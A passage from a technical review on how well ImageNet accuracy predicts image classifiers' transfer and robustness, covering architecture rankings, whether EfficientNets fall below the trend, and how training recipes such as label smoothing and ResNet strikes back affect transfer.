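| Insects (museum specimens of beetles) | 291 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| HAM10000 (skin lesions) | 7 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
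| MLC2008 (coral reefs) | 9 | 0.48 | 0.81 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 | 0.48 | 0.60 |
| Concrete (cracks) | 2 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | −0.10 | 0.45 |
| Natural (types of scene) | 6 | −0.38 | 0.19 |
| Powerline (power lines) | 2 | −0.44 | 0.29 |

On three datasets, networks that did better on ImageNet tended to do worse. Tuggener and colleagues conclude that, for these tasks, picking an architecture at random would be better than searching for one on ImageNet. The zero correlation on the concrete dataset is less informative, because nearly all the networks made almost no errors on it.

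Again, a dataset's resemblance to ImageNet didn't predict whether better ImageNet models would do better on it. The correlation with ImageNet accuracy was negative for the Natural dataset, which consists of ordinary photographs of places such as forests and streets, but almost perfect for the beetle dataset, which consists of images of museum specimens.

The number of categories mattered more than the number of images. When each dataset was compared with the version of ImageNet closest to it in number of categories, the average correlation between models' performance on the two was 0.51, up from 0.19 with the full ImageNet. All three negative correlations became positive. Versions with fewer categories also have fewer images, so Tuggener and colleagues made another version with all 1,000 categories but only ten images in each. Performance on it correlated only slightly better with performance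 on those three datasets than performance on the full ImageNet did.

Depth seems to be part of the reason. Deeper networks had slightly lower errors on the full ImageNet (a correlation of −0.21 between depth and error) but higher errors on only five of its categories (0.51). Depth may help distinguish 1,000 categories but make a network harder to train for an easier task. On the Powerline, Natural and CIFAR-100 datasets, deeper networks also had higher errors on their training images, so overfitting was not the cause.

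Fang and colleagues found little sign that the number of categories matters, but they used pretrained models. When Tuggener and colleagues started from ImageNet weights instead of random ones, the correlation with ImageNet rose most on the datasets where pretraining helped most, including Natural. On Powerline, the errors became so small that ImageNet accuracy had little left to predict. The negative correlations therefore matter mainly to people who design architectures or train them from random weights, and much less to those who fine-tune.

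### A deliberately different ImageNet

Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) found nearly the opposite in *ImageNot*. They built a dataset with 1,000 categories and 1,000 training images in each, similar in size to ImageNet but different in most other respects. Its categories do not overlap with ImageNet's and include "cleats" and "batter" instead of dozens of dog breeds. The images come from LAION-5B, a collection of more than 5 billion captioned images from the web.

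The dataset includes the images whose captions best matched a dictionary definition of the category, as measured by a language model. The language model was not trained on ImageNet, so the selection could not favour pictures like those in ImageNet. No person checked the labels, and they are much noisier than ImageNet's. A network trained to tell which of the two datasets a picture came from was right 97% of the time, which confirms that the datasets differ.

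Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine landmark architectures on ImageNot from random weights. From worst to best on ImageNet, they were AlexNet, VGG-19, MobileNetV3, DenseNet-161, Inception v3, ResNet-152, the vision transformer ViT-B/16, ConvNeXt-Large and EfficientNetV2-L. They ranked in the same order on ImageNot. Accuracies were much lower on ImageNot, about 40% to 60% compared with 57% to 85% on ImageNet, but the best model scored about 1.5 times as high as AlexNet on both. When the researchers divided every accuracy by AlexNet's, the two sets of results had a correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01.

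To avoid steering the results towards the order they expected, they gave every architecture the same tuning budget and widened the range of settings only if some network failed to train at all. Tuning that favoured one model over another is therefore unlikely to explain the results.

The experiment does not completely isolate the effect of architecture, because each network started from its own ImageNet training settings. ResNet-152 used a simple recipe with 90 passes through the data. ConvNeXt-Large and EfficientNetV2-L used recipes with up to 600 passes and several modern kinds of augmentation, although training could stop early. Some of the newer networks' lead may come from these recipes. The result therefore suggests that the combined progress in architectures and recipes carries over to a very different set of web images.

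Still, EfficientNetV2-L, a later member of the EfficientNet family, ranked first on both datasets. If its design suited only ImageNet's pictures and categories, it should have ranked lower on ImageNot. Salaudeen and Hardt conclude that there may be little special about ImageNet as a benchmark beyond its scale and diversity.

However, ImageNet was better pretraining data than ImageNot. When only the last layer was trained on CIFAR-10, models pretrained on ImageNet clearly beat those pretrained on ImageNot. After full fine-tuning, accuracy on the pretraining dataset still predicted accuracy on CIFAR-10, with a correlation of 0.95 for ImageNet and 0.83 for ImageNot.

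### Why the random networks and the landmarks disagree

The two teams' CIFAR-10 results can be compared directly because both trained on it from random weights. Salaudeen and Hardt's landmark architectures kept their ImageNet order on average, although many of the best ones were too close to rank. For Tuggener and colleagues' random networks, the correlation between ImageNet and CIFAR-10 performance was −0.10. The dataset and the number of categories are the same, so at least part of the difference in results must come from the networks or their training.

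The range of networks is probably the biggest factor. ResNet-152 needs about 11.5 billion operations per image, roughly 30 times as many as any of the random networks, and several of the other landmarks also differ greatly in size and age. Suppose a network's score on any task is the sum of a general ability and a task-specific part. If the standard deviation is 8 points for general ability and 2 points for each task-specific part, the correlation between two tasks is 64/(64 + 4), or 0.94. If the standard deviation of general ability is only 1 point among networks that need equal computation, the correlation for the same tasks falls to 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2.

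A narrow range of accuracy can weaken a correlation but cannot make it negative. A negative correlation requires some feature that helps on one task and hurts on the other, as depth did in the random networks. Such trade-offs could easily exist among the landmark models too but be hidden by the much larger differences in general ability.

The teams also selected their networks differently. Salaudeen and Hardt chose influential architectures, judged partly by whether the main software libraries offered them. Researchers had already used many of these designs for other tasks, and a design that worked only on ImageNet would have been less likely to become popular. A random sample contains many networks that no one would have published. The influential architectures are therefore better evidence of the progress researchers made with ImageNet as their benchmark, while the random networks are better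 evidence of what could go wrong in an automated search that uses ImageNet alone.

Short training may also have contributed. Tuggener and colleagues trained on ImageNet for only ten passes, which may favour networks that learn quickly over those that end up best. They tested longer training on the three datasets with negative correlations. On CIFAR-10, the order of 20 networks barely changed between 30 and 200 passes, and when they trained all 500 for 200 passes, the correlation with ImageNet fell slightly further. But these checks did not include longer training on ImageNet itself, so the ImageNet order could still partly reflect learning speed. Chance differences between training runs are a less likely explanation, because when the team trained two of the networks 250 times each on CIFAR-10, the two networks' results hardly overlapped.

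Finally, ImageNot has 1,000 categories, like ImageNet, so it could not have revealed the effect that Tuggener and colleagues found when they reduced the number of categories. Their results suggest that the ranking should hold well with that many categories. But the number of categories doesn't fully explain how well the ranking holds, since CIFAR-100 had a correlation of only 0.60 with the 100-category version of ImageNet. Training the landmark architectures from random weights on tasks with two or five categories would show whether their ranking holds there too.

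## What is the evidence that EfficientNets fall below the trend?

The main evidence comes from Naganuma and colleagues, who fine-tuned 30 EfficientNets on new tasks and tested them on an unfamiliar kind of picture. The EfficientNets tended to do worse than other models with similar ImageNet scores. The study is large, but it gives no figure for how much worse they did, and other teams' results are mixed. In the comparisons described earlier, EfficientNetV2-L kept its first place when Salaudeen and Hardt trained it on ImageNot, and EfficientNet-B0 was the best of Goldblum and colleagues' three very small networks at classification under distribution shift.

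### The 100-model experiment

Naganuma and colleagues published the final version of their study in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025. They took their 100 models from timm, a public library of pretrained image classifiers. Three are CLIP models, which they tested without fine-tuning, and five are self-supervised models with no ImageNet accuracy. That leaves 92 fine-tuned models to plot against ImageNet accuracy, including 30 EfficientNets, 25 ResNets, 12 RegNets and 11 ConvNeXts.

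They used four main datasets, each with pictures of several kinds or from several sources, called domains. In each dataset, they held out one domain for testing and fine-tuned on the rest. The last two columns show the accuracy of two of the models on the held-out domain, averaged over three runs with one fixed learning rate.

| Dataset | Fine-tuned on | Tested on | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt-base |
|---|---|---|---|---|
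| PACS (7 categories) | Cartoons, photographs, sketches | Art | 82.8% | 93.5% |
| OfficeHome (65) | Clip art, product pictures, photographs | Art | 60.5% | 77.2% |
| DomainNet (345) | Photographs, paintings, sketches, quick drawings, infographics | Clip art | 57.0% | 69.5% |
| VLCS (5) | Photographs from three collections | Photographs from a fourth | 73.9% | 77.9% |

ConvNeXt-base scores 8.3 points higher than ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Its lead is larger on the three datasets with drawings or art, and smaller on VLCS, which contains only photographs.

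For each model and dataset, Naganuma and colleagues tried eight learning rates, from 0.0001 to 0.5, and three strengths of weight decay, a penalty on large weights. They ran this grid using stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with momentum. If a model family had been pretrained with a different optimiser, they also tried that one, which was RMSProp for EfficientNets. They kept the settings that gave the best accuracy on held-out images from the fine-tuning domains. They did not use the test domain to choose settings, which matches practice, since users rarely have labelled examples of a future shift. The whole project took more than 120,000 GPU hours.

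That much tuning was probably worthwhile, because fine-tuning settings can affect accuracy as much as the choice of model. In *Reappraising Domain Generalization in Neural Networks* (2021), an Inception-ResNet averaged 89.0% over the four PACS domains with SGD but only 77.7% with Adam, another common optimiser. In the same paper, the best network on ImageNet was also the best on PACS, which supports the general trend.

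Every model was fine-tuned for 5,000 steps of 32 images. The total of 160,000 images is 16 times the size of PACS but less than a third the size of DomainNet, so results on DomainNet depend partly on how quickly a model learns a new task.

### A shortfall without a number

Across the models, accuracy on the held-out domain rose strongly with ImageNet accuracy. EfficientNets tended to fall below the trend of the other models, while RegNets did not. Some ResNets with newer training recipes also did worse than expected from their ImageNet accuracy. After fine-tuning, the EfficientNets were also poorly calibrated on the held-out domains, meaning their confidence scores did not match their accuracy.

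The 30 EfficientNets include sizes B0 to B5, trained in several ways, and five "lite" versions. Some were trained with extra data augmentation, and six were trained on an additional 300 million unlabelled images. Both methods improved accuracy on the held-out domains, but the family still fell below the trend. A single training recipe is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

However, Naganuma and colleagues show the shortfall only in scatter plots. They report no correlation coefficient, average distance from a fitted line or significance test, so it is hard to tell whether a typical EfficientNet loses one point or five, or whether the loss is similar on all four datasets.

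A significance test would also need to account for the 30 EfficientNets being variants of one basic network, which makes them closer to a single observation than to 30 independent ones. Having so many does help in one way, because a gap that recurs across a whole family is less likely to come from random variation between training runs. On VLCS, the accuracy of a ResNet-152 had a standard deviation of 2.1 points over three runs, although Naganuma and colleagues call such variation negligible. A small gap between two models on VLCS is therefore weak evidence.

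The size of the shortfall also depends on which models set the trend. Ten models outside the family score above 84% on ImageNet: eight ConvNeXts and two vision transformers. Eight of these ten had pretrained on versions of ImageNet with 12 to 14 million images, about ten times as many as ImageNet-1k. Naganuma and colleagues found that more pretraining data improved accuracy on the held-out domains, so the best EfficientNets are competing with models that have an advantage beyond their ImageNet scores. (Three of the four EfficientNets above 84% also had extra data, though without human labels.)

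RegNets are a better comparison because they come from the same period and are also convolutional networks. But the best RegNet scores 80.8% on ImageNet, and 16 of the 30 EfficientNets score higher, so only the other 14 can be compared directly with RegNets. Even these 14 have far fewer parameters than RegNets with similar ImageNet scores.

Naganuma and colleagues saw similar patterns on other held-out domains of PACS and OfficeHome and on a set of camera-trap photographs. They also fine-tuned their models on Camelyon17, the tissue slides from five hospitals. Larger models did better there too, but every model scored above 90%, which left little room for differences between families. Some of the models Miller and colleagues tested did far worse on Camelyon17, so the choice of hospital or the fine-tuning settings may have made this version of the test easier.

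### The same models before fine-tuning

The most important limit on the claim is that the EfficientNets followed the general trend in other plots from the same study. In these plots, Naganuma and colleagues compared ImageNet accuracy with the unmodified models' accuracy on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-V2 and the validation images with Beyer and colleagues' corrected labels.

This makes adaptive overfitting an unlikely explanation. If luck with the 50,000 validation images had inflated the EfficientNets' scores by several points, the models should also have fallen below the trend on ImageNet-V2. Tan and Le's check against the secret test labels also supports this conclusion. The result also suggests that EfficientNets are not unusually fragile when the pictures change but the categories stay the same. However, a small shortfall could go unnoticed in these plots, particularly on ImageNet-A,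 where the trend is steep.

So the problem appears when the models have to learn a new task, and it may have little to do with the shift to art or clip art. Across all the fine-tuning runs, models that did well on the fine-tuning domains usually did well on the held-out domain too, as long as their accuracy on the fine-tuning domains was high enough. An EfficientNet that does poorly on art may therefore also do poorly on new images from the domains it was fine-tuned on, such as cartoons and photographs. If so, the shortfall is in ordinary transfer. A plot of ImageNet accuracy against accuracy on the fine-tuning domains would help settle this, but the published plots against ImageNet accuracy show only the held-out domain.

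Across all models, accuracy on the shifted ImageNet sets predicted accuracy after fine-tuning. The relationship was weaker at the highest accuracies on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, where the last few points brought little improvement on the new tasks. Gains on ImageNet-V2 and the corrected labels transferred better.

### Seven tenths of a point on ImageNet-V2

Touvron, Vedaldi and colleagues (2020) reported in *Fixing the Train-Test Resolution Discrepancy* that some EfficientNets fall short on ImageNet-V2. The paper is mainly about improving EfficientNets with FixRes, which briefly trains the last layers further at the image resolution used for testing. Touvron and colleagues also wanted to know whether the scores were reliable, because they were concerned that architecture search greatly increases the number of choices researchers make using the validation images.

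In their main example, EfficientNet-B3 and a ResNeXt-101 (a ResNet variant) that had already been trained with FixRes performed equally well on ImageNet, where the B3 scored 84.1%. On ImageNet-V2, the ResNeXt scored 74.6% and the B3 73.9%. Touvron and colleagues concluded that this kind of EfficientNet tends to overfit.

However, the B3 was trained with Noisy Student, a method in which one network labels a large collection of unlabelled pictures and another learns from them together with ImageNet. Its developers had used the ImageNet validation images to filter the 300 million unlabelled pictures, which may have given the model an advantage on the validation images. The gap could therefore be due to the training data rather than the EfficientNet design.

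The ResNeXt was also trained on a much larger dataset than ImageNet, in a project that used on the order of a billion images. Taori and colleagues found that the best models trained with extra data lost about a point less on ImageNet-V2 than expected, so the 0.7 points could reflect an unusually good ResNeXt as easily as a bad EfficientNet.

The 0.7-point gap could also be due to chance. It amounts to 70 of the 10,000 images in ImageNet-V2. If exactly one of the two models is right on 10% to 15% of images, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of 0.3 to 0.4 points. The gap is then about two standard deviations, so this single pair is suggestive but weak evidence. Touvron and colleagues offer further evidence in a plot where the Noisy Student models generally fall below the billion-image ones.

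Their tables also include EfficientNets trained on ImageNet alone with AdvProp, a method that adds deliberately misleading images to the training. These models have the same architectures but no filtered extra data, so they provide another check. The last column below gives the estimated ImageNet-V2 score of an AdvProp EfficientNet with the same ImageNet accuracy, interpolated between neighbouring sizes.

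| Noisy Student model | ImageNet | ImageNet-V2 | AdvProp at the same ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| B0 | 78.8% | 67.7% | 66.7% |
| B1 | 81.5% | 70.9% | 70.3% |
| B2 | 82.4% | 72.3% | 71.6% |
| B3 | 84.1% | 73.9% | 74.3% |
| B4 | 85.3% | 75.7% | 76.1% |

If filtering had inflated the ImageNet scores of all the Noisy Student models, they should do worse than the AdvProp models in every row. Only B3 and B4 do, by 0.4 points each, while the three smaller models do better by 0.6 to 1.0 points. Filtering may have affected only the stronger models, but differences this small could also be noise.

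### How a gap fits with an almost perfect line

Even if the 0.7-point gap is real, it is compatible with the R² of 0.996 that Miller and colleagues found between ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 accuracy. Such fits include models with a wide range of accuracies, about 60 percentage points in a similar fit by Recht and colleagues, so a distance of half a point from the line hardly affects R².

In the earlier example with an R² of 0.996, models were also typically half a point from the line. With that much scatter, the difference between two models with equal ImageNet accuracy has a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, so roughly a third of such pairs would differ by 0.7 points or more. One pair with a gap of that size is therefore unsurprising. Only a whole family of models consistently on one side of the line would show a departure from the trend.

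A model can also fall below the line and still be an excellent choice. In Touvron and colleagues' comparison, the largest EfficientNet had the highest ImageNet-V2 score, 80.8%, after FixRes training. The Noisy Student B7 scored 78.5% with 66 million parameters, while a ResNeXt with 829 million scored 77.8%.

### Camera traps and retinas

Fang and colleagues provide some independent evidence on transfer without a shift. Their 19 models include two EfficientNets, B0 and B4, and they note that these two did slightly worse than the others on the camera traps and the eye images. The table compares each EfficientNet with models of similar ImageNet accuracy, with all measures on a scale from 0 to 100.

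| Test | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNeXt-50 | EfficientNet-B4 | PNASNet | ConvNeXt-tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.7 | 77.6 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 82.5 |
| Camera traps | 71.0 | 73.7 | 73.5 | 75.2 | 78.5 |
| Eye damage | 92.0 | 92.1 | 92.1 | 92.7 | 93.0 |
| Melanoma | 94.6 | 95.9 | 95.5 | 95.8 | 96.3 |
| Satellite images | 98.8 | 99.2 | 98.7 | 99.2 | 99.1 |
| Cassava leaves | 87.6 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 87.8 | 88.9 |
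| Proteins | 69.4 | 69.1 | 69.5 | 69.4 | 69.9 |

The clearest gap is on the camera traps, where B0 scores 2.7 points below the ResNeXt and B4 scores 5 points below the ConvNeXt. The test set has more than 15,000 photographs, so sampling chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, even though many of the photographs come from the same bursts. The eye dataset has far fewer test images, so its gaps of less than a point are much weaker evidence. On the proteins, the EfficientNets did about as well as the others.

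Fang and colleagues tuned every model separately, so poor tuning is not an obvious explanation for the EfficientNets' results. But other models also did worse than expected on the camera-trap dataset. An Inception-ResNet with 80.4% on ImageNet scored 70.7%, lower than either EfficientNet, while an old VGG network with 73.4% on ImageNet scored 75.9%. The stronger models' scores vary so much on this dataset that falling below the trend is not unusual.

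### Unseen horses

The best-known result in favour of EfficientNets comes from a different task, pose estimation. Mathis, Biasi and colleagues (2019), in *Pretraining boosts out-of-domain robustness for pose estimation*, trained networks to locate 22 body parts, such as the eye, elbow and hoof, in video frames of racehorses. They had 8,114 labelled frames of 30 horses. They fine-tuned each network on ten horses, then tested it on new frames of those horses and on the other twenty, which differed in coat, background and lighting. They did this for three random choices of ten horses.

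The comparison covered 13 networks with ImageNet accuracies from 60% to 84%: four sizes of MobileNetV2, two ResNets and seven EfficientNets. A body part counted as found if the network's placement was off by no more than 30% of the distance between the horse's nose and eye. On familiar horses, all the ResNets and EfficientNets found at least 99.8% of the parts. On unseen horses, the results differed clearly.

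| Network | Parts found on unseen horses |
|---|---|
| Best MobileNetV2 | 77.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 81.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 81.6% |
| EfficientNet-B1 | 84.5% |
| EfficientNet-B2 | 84.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 86.6% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 86.9% |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 87.7% |
| EfficientNet-B6 | 88.4% |

The larger EfficientNets were the best networks tested, and ImageNet accuracy predicted average error on unseen horses with an R² of 0.93. Each extra point of ImageNet accuracy reduced error almost three times as much on unseen horses as on familiar ones. Pretraining also helped a great deal. With enough data and training time, networks that started from random weights could nearly match the pretrained ones on familiar horses, but they never caught up on unseen ones. EfficientNets can therefore transfer what they learned on ImageNet to a new task under distribution shift.

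However, the larger EfficientNets could come first and still fall below the trend. No other network in the experiment scores as high on ImageNet, so a ConvNeXt or a RegNet with the same ImageNet accuracy might have done better. The fairest comparison is with ResNet-101. B2 did no better than ResNet-101 on unseen horses, although in Naganuma and colleagues' list a comparable B2 scores 80.1% on ImageNet and ResNet-101 only 77.4%. B0 was 2.7 points worse than ResNet-101, despite ranking just above it on ImageNet in Mathis and colleagues' ordering. This is only slight evidence of a shortfall, because the experiment had two ResNets and three choices of horses, but it makes the result a weaker counterexample than the ranking suggests.

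The result also varies by body part. Compared with ResNet-50, B0 was 8 points worse at finding noses and 11 points worse at eyes, but 3 to 5 points better at feet. The overall result is an average over 22 parts, so another choice of parts could have reversed the order of the two networks.

The studies also tuned their models differently. Mathis and colleagues chose their learning schedules by accuracy on unseen horses, mainly to give networks without pretraining the best chance. They tuned the schedule separately for ResNet-50 and for B0, B3 and B5, and gave each remaining ResNet and EfficientNet the schedule of a similar network. Naganuma and colleagues never used the held-out domain to choose settings. If EfficientNets are more sensitive to the schedule than other models, tuning on the shifted data could hide a shortfall that would appear in ordinary use.

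### Later comparisons

No other team appears to have repeated the 100-model experiment. The closest later result is in *Which Backbone to Use* (2024), which fine-tuned a range of pretrained models on natural, medical and other images, with an emphasis on small datasets. EfficientNetV2-S had the highest ImageNet accuracy of the models, at 84.2%, but was not the best on any of the fine-tuning datasets.

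This is consistent with EfficientNets falling below the trend but does not establish it. EfficientNetV2 is a later design, and a model can stay close to the trend without ever ranking first. The paper describes EfficientNetV2's fine-tuning results as decent and still recommends EfficientNets, ConvNeXts and RegNets over transformers when there is little data. It also tested on new pictures from the same sources as the fine-tuning data, so its results do not directly measure robustness to distribution shift.

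Its most interesting comparison is on Stanford Dogs and Tiny ImageNet, two datasets whose pictures come from ImageNet. A ConvNeXt beat the EfficientNet there too, even though the EfficientNet had the higher ImageNet score. An unfamiliar source of pictures cannot explain that loss, so the cause must be something else, such as how the two models respond to fine-tuning.

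## Can a training recipe raise the ImageNet score without improving transfer?

EfficientNets differ from their competitors in both architecture and training recipe, so comparing families does not show which of these two differences limits transfer. Several teams that changed only the recipe found that it can raise ImageNet accuracy by as much as four points while adding almost nothing on a new task. Some changes that help on ImageNet sharply reduce transfer accuracy with linear probes. Fine-tuning recovers most of the loss, but with some recipes a ResNet still transfers worse than one with older weights and a much lower ImageNet score.

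### Four settings from the Inception recipe

Kornblith and colleagues found that the training recipe affects how well ImageNet accuracy predicts transfer. With linear probes, the correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average transfer accuracy was 0.99 for networks they retrained but only 0.37 for published weights. The published ResNets and DenseNets transferred best, even though NASNet Large scored at least five points higher than any of them on ImageNet.

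They traced the problem to four settings in the Inception training recipe, which several other models also used. The recipe uses label smoothing, which sets the target for the right category slightly below 100%, and dropout, which randomly switches off some of the inputs to the final layer during training. It adds an auxiliary head, a second classifier attached partway through the network. It also leaves out the learned scale that normally follows batch normalisation, a step that standardises a layer's outputs.

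These settings usually changed ImageNet accuracy by less than a percentage point. But together they lowered linear-probe accuracy by about as much as the gap between the best and worst retrained networks.

Label smoothing, dropout and the auxiliary head are still useful for competing on the ImageNet leaderboard. They raised Inception-ResNet v2's ImageNet accuracy from 80.3% to 81.4% and, with one further regulariser, NASNet Large's from 80.8% to 82.5%.

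Removing weight decay substantially lowered accuracy on ImageNet and on all but one of the other datasets, so not all regularisation hurts transfer. Stopping training early helps but doesn't solve the problem. When Kornblith and colleagues saved copies of Inception v4 during training, the heavily regularised versions typically gave better linear probes before they reached their best ImageNet accuracy. On most datasets, though, the best copy without the regularisers still beat every copy with them.

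The settings mattered much less after fine-tuning. Restoring the batch-normalisation scale and removing label smoothing still helped. Dropout and the auxiliary head sometimes improved the results, but only if the researchers also used them during fine-tuning. They may therefore have worked by regularising the fine-tuning, without improving the pretrained weights.

### Losses that pack each category tightly

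In a later study, *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (2020), Kornblith, Chen and colleagues offer an explanation for the damage to linear probes. They trained ResNet-50s on ImageNet with nine different losses or regularisers, eight networks for each. The usual loss, softmax cross-entropy, rises as the network gives the right category a lower probability. Networks trained with it had the lowest ImageNet accuracy of the nine groups, but produced the best linear probes on most of eight other datasets.

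Just before its final layer, a ResNet-50 turns each image into a list of 2,048 numbers, its features. A linear probe has only these features to work with. To measure how tightly the features of each category cluster, the researchers calculated

class separation = 1 − d_within / d_total,

where d_within is the average distance between two images of the same category and d_total is the average distance between any two images, with every category weighted equally. The distance is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two lists. Class separation is 0 if images of the same category are as far apart as any others, and 1 if all images of a category have features pointing in the same direction.

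The table shows seven of the nine losses. Stanford Cars is a dataset of 196 makes and models of car. The last column is the average across all eight datasets.

| Loss or regulariser | ImageNet | Class separation | Cars, linear probe | Cars, fine-tuned | Average, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 77.0% | 0.35 | 60.3% | 91.3% | 86.2% |
| Label smoothing | 77.6% | 0.42 | 54.8% | 91.2% | 86.3% |
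| Sigmoid | 77.9% | 0.43 | 56.1% | 91.8% | 86.3% |
| Dropout | 77.5% | 0.46 | 54.7% | 91.2% | 86.4% |
| Logit penalty | 77.7% | 0.60 | 48.3% | 91.2% | 86.2% |
| Cosine softmax | 77.9% | 0.64 | 36.7% | 91.3% | 85.1% |
| Squared error | 77.2% | 0.85 | 15.3% | 91.4% | 85.6% |

With softmax, two images of the same category are on average 65% as far apart as two images chosen at random, compared with 15% for squared error. Across the nine losses, class separation had a rank correlation of −0.93 with average linear-probe accuracy.

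Cars show why tight clusters can hurt transfer. ImageNet has only ten broad categories of car, such as "sports car". A network that gives all sports cars nearly the same features does well on ImageNet, but a linear probe has little information to tell one model of sports car from another. On a dataset of 37 cat and dog breeds, 25 of which are also ImageNet categories, label smoothing instead raised linear-probe accuracy from 92.0% to 92.9%.

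The nine losses differ in many ways, so the correlation alone does not prove that class separation causes the damage. A more convincing experiment uses only cosine softmax and varies its temperature, which controls how tightly the features cluster. Raising the temperature from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6%, but class separation rose from 0.56 to 0.77 and accuracy on cars fell from 45.1% to 25.7%. At a temperature of 0.01, the network scored only 74.9% on ImageNet but 62.9% on cars, better than ordinary softmax. Temperature could still affect the features in other ways, but the comparison between 0.04 and 0.08 rules out ImageNet accuracy and the type of loss as explanations.

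Kornblith and colleagues also replaced the networks' final layers with new ones trained on 40,000 of the ImageNet validation images, and tested them on the other 10,000. Softmax features did worst, and features with more class separation did much better. The researchers conclude that the tightly clustered features had overfitted to ImageNet's categories rather than to its individual images.

A model specialised to ImageNet's categories can do better on new kinds of pictures of them and still have worse features for a new task. Without retraining, cosine softmax beat ordinary softmax by 3.0 points on ImageNet-Sketch and 1.9 on ImageNet-R, but its linear probe was 23.6 points worse on cars.

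The problem also appeared on images very different from ImageNet's. On a test set of 22,431 chest X-rays, linear probes on softmax features performed best for four of five conditions and tied for best on the fifth.

### Why fine-tuning hides most of the difference

After fine-tuning, the differences on cars almost disappeared, and the best loss beat softmax by only 0.2 points on average across eight datasets. To find out why, Kornblith and colleagues compared the networks layer by layer. The first two-thirds of the network responded to images in much the same way whatever the loss. The choice of loss mainly affected the last third, which is also the part that fine-tuning changes most.

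Fine-tuning did not fully close the gap for every loss. Cosine softmax still averaged 1.1 points less than ordinary softmax, mostly because of SUN397, a dataset of scenes, where it scored 56.9% against 63.4%. Logit normalisation had a similar shortfall on that dataset. But for widely used losses such as label smoothing and sigmoid, a gain of half a point to a point on ImageNet usually brought no measurable gain after fine-tuning.

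Some changes to a recipe raise ImageNet accuracy without tightening the clusters. AutoAugment, which applies a learned set of distortions to the training images, raised the softmax network's accuracy from 77.0% to 77.7% but left class separation at 0.35. It also gave a further gain when added to the better losses, whereas combining several losses and final-layer regularisers gave no meaningful further gain. Augmentation therefore seems to improve the network in a different way from the losses, so a recipe that changes both may gain accuracy in both ways.

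### Four more points for the same ResNet-50

The most influential of these combined recipes come from *ResNet strikes back* (Wightman, Touvron and Jégou, 2021). The paper kept the original ResNet-50 architecture and searched for the training procedure that would give it the highest ImageNet accuracy. It produced three recipes, A1 to A3, which need different amounts of compute. The last row of the table shows the average accuracy over five datasets after fine-tuning.

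| | PyTorch default | A1 | A2 | A3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes through the data | 90 | 600 | 300 | 100 |
| Width of training images (pixels) | 224 | 224 | 224 | 160 |
| Loss | Softmax | Sigmoid | Sigmoid | Sigmoid |
| Optimiser | SGD | LAMB | LAMB | LAMB |
| RandAugment, Mixup and CutMix | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Label smoothing | No | Yes | No | No |
| Stochastic depth, repeated augmentation | No | Yes | Yes | No |
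| ImageNet accuracy | 76.1% | 80.4% | 79.8% | 78.1% |
| Average after fine-tuning | 89.7% | 89.9% | 89.9% | 89.3% |

Mixup blends two training images, and CutMix pastes a piece of one onto another. The sigmoid loss, or binary cross-entropy, treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question, so a blend of a dog and a car can count fully as both. LAMB is an optimiser related to Adam and suited to large batches. Stochastic depth skips random layers during training, and repeated augmentation puts several distorted copies of an image in the same batch.

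Wightman and colleagues had tried so many settings that they checked whether they had overfitted the validation images. They trained the A2 network 100 times, changing only the random seed. The scores ranged from 79.5% to 80.0%, and the best run on ImageNet was not the best on ImageNet-V2. Picking the best seed could therefore add about a quarter of a point over the average run, far less than the recipes' total gain. The differences between recipes also carried over to new images, with A1 beating A3 by 2.3 points on ImageNet and 2.6 on ImageNet-V2.

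The gains did not fully carry over to new tasks. A1 added 4.3 points on ImageNet but only about 0.3 on the average of the five datasets. A2 gained as much on average, but all of that gain came from iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs with only 3,003 test images. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, it did slightly worse than the default weights. A3 was two points better than the default on ImageNet but 0.3 worse on the five datasets. Wightman and colleagues suggest that its smaller training images may explain the worse transfer.

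The default weights already scored about 98% on two of the datasets, which left little room for improvement. There was more room on CIFAR-100 (86.6% with the default weights) and cars (92.5%), but no recipe gained more than 0.3 points on either.

On a plot of transfer accuracy against ImageNet accuracy, the A1 network is far to the right of the default network but barely higher. If the default network is on the trend line, A1 will be below the line, even though it does at least as well as the default network on the new tasks. A model can therefore fall below the line merely because part of its ImageNet gain doesn't transfer to other tasks.

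A recipe can also favour one architecture over another, even when both models are trained identically. Wightman and colleagues trained ResNet-50 and DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, with a recipe tuned for ResNet-50 and again with one tuned for DeiT-S. On ImageNet, ResNet-50 led 79.9% to 79.6% with its own recipe, while DeiT-S led 80.4% to 79.2% with the other. On ImageNet-V2, DeiT-S was ahead with both recipes, though by only 0.2 points with the ResNet-50 recipe.

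### The same ResNets after fine-tuning, under a shift

Naganuma and colleagues tested 100 models on unfamiliar domains, including ResNets trained with several recipes. After the same kind of fine-tuning, ResNets trained with the A1 to A3 recipes often did worse than the original ResNets, even though the original weights have much lower ImageNet scores.

A second modern recipe had the opposite result. PyTorch's *How to Train State-Of-The-Art Models Using TorchVision’s Latest Primitives* (2021) describes a recipe developed to improve the pretrained models in torchvision, its library of vision models. Naganuma and colleagues found that the resulting "v2" ResNets consistently beat the originals on the held-out domains.

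In their list of models, the v2 ResNet-50 has an ImageNet accuracy of 80.9% and the A2 version 80.8%. (The A2 figure is a point higher than the one Wightman and colleagues report, probably because the list uses larger test images.) So two networks can have the same architecture, the same pretraining images and nearly the same ImageNet accuracy, yet after fine-tuning one can do better than the original ResNet-50 and the other worse, and we can't tell which from their ImageNet accuracy.

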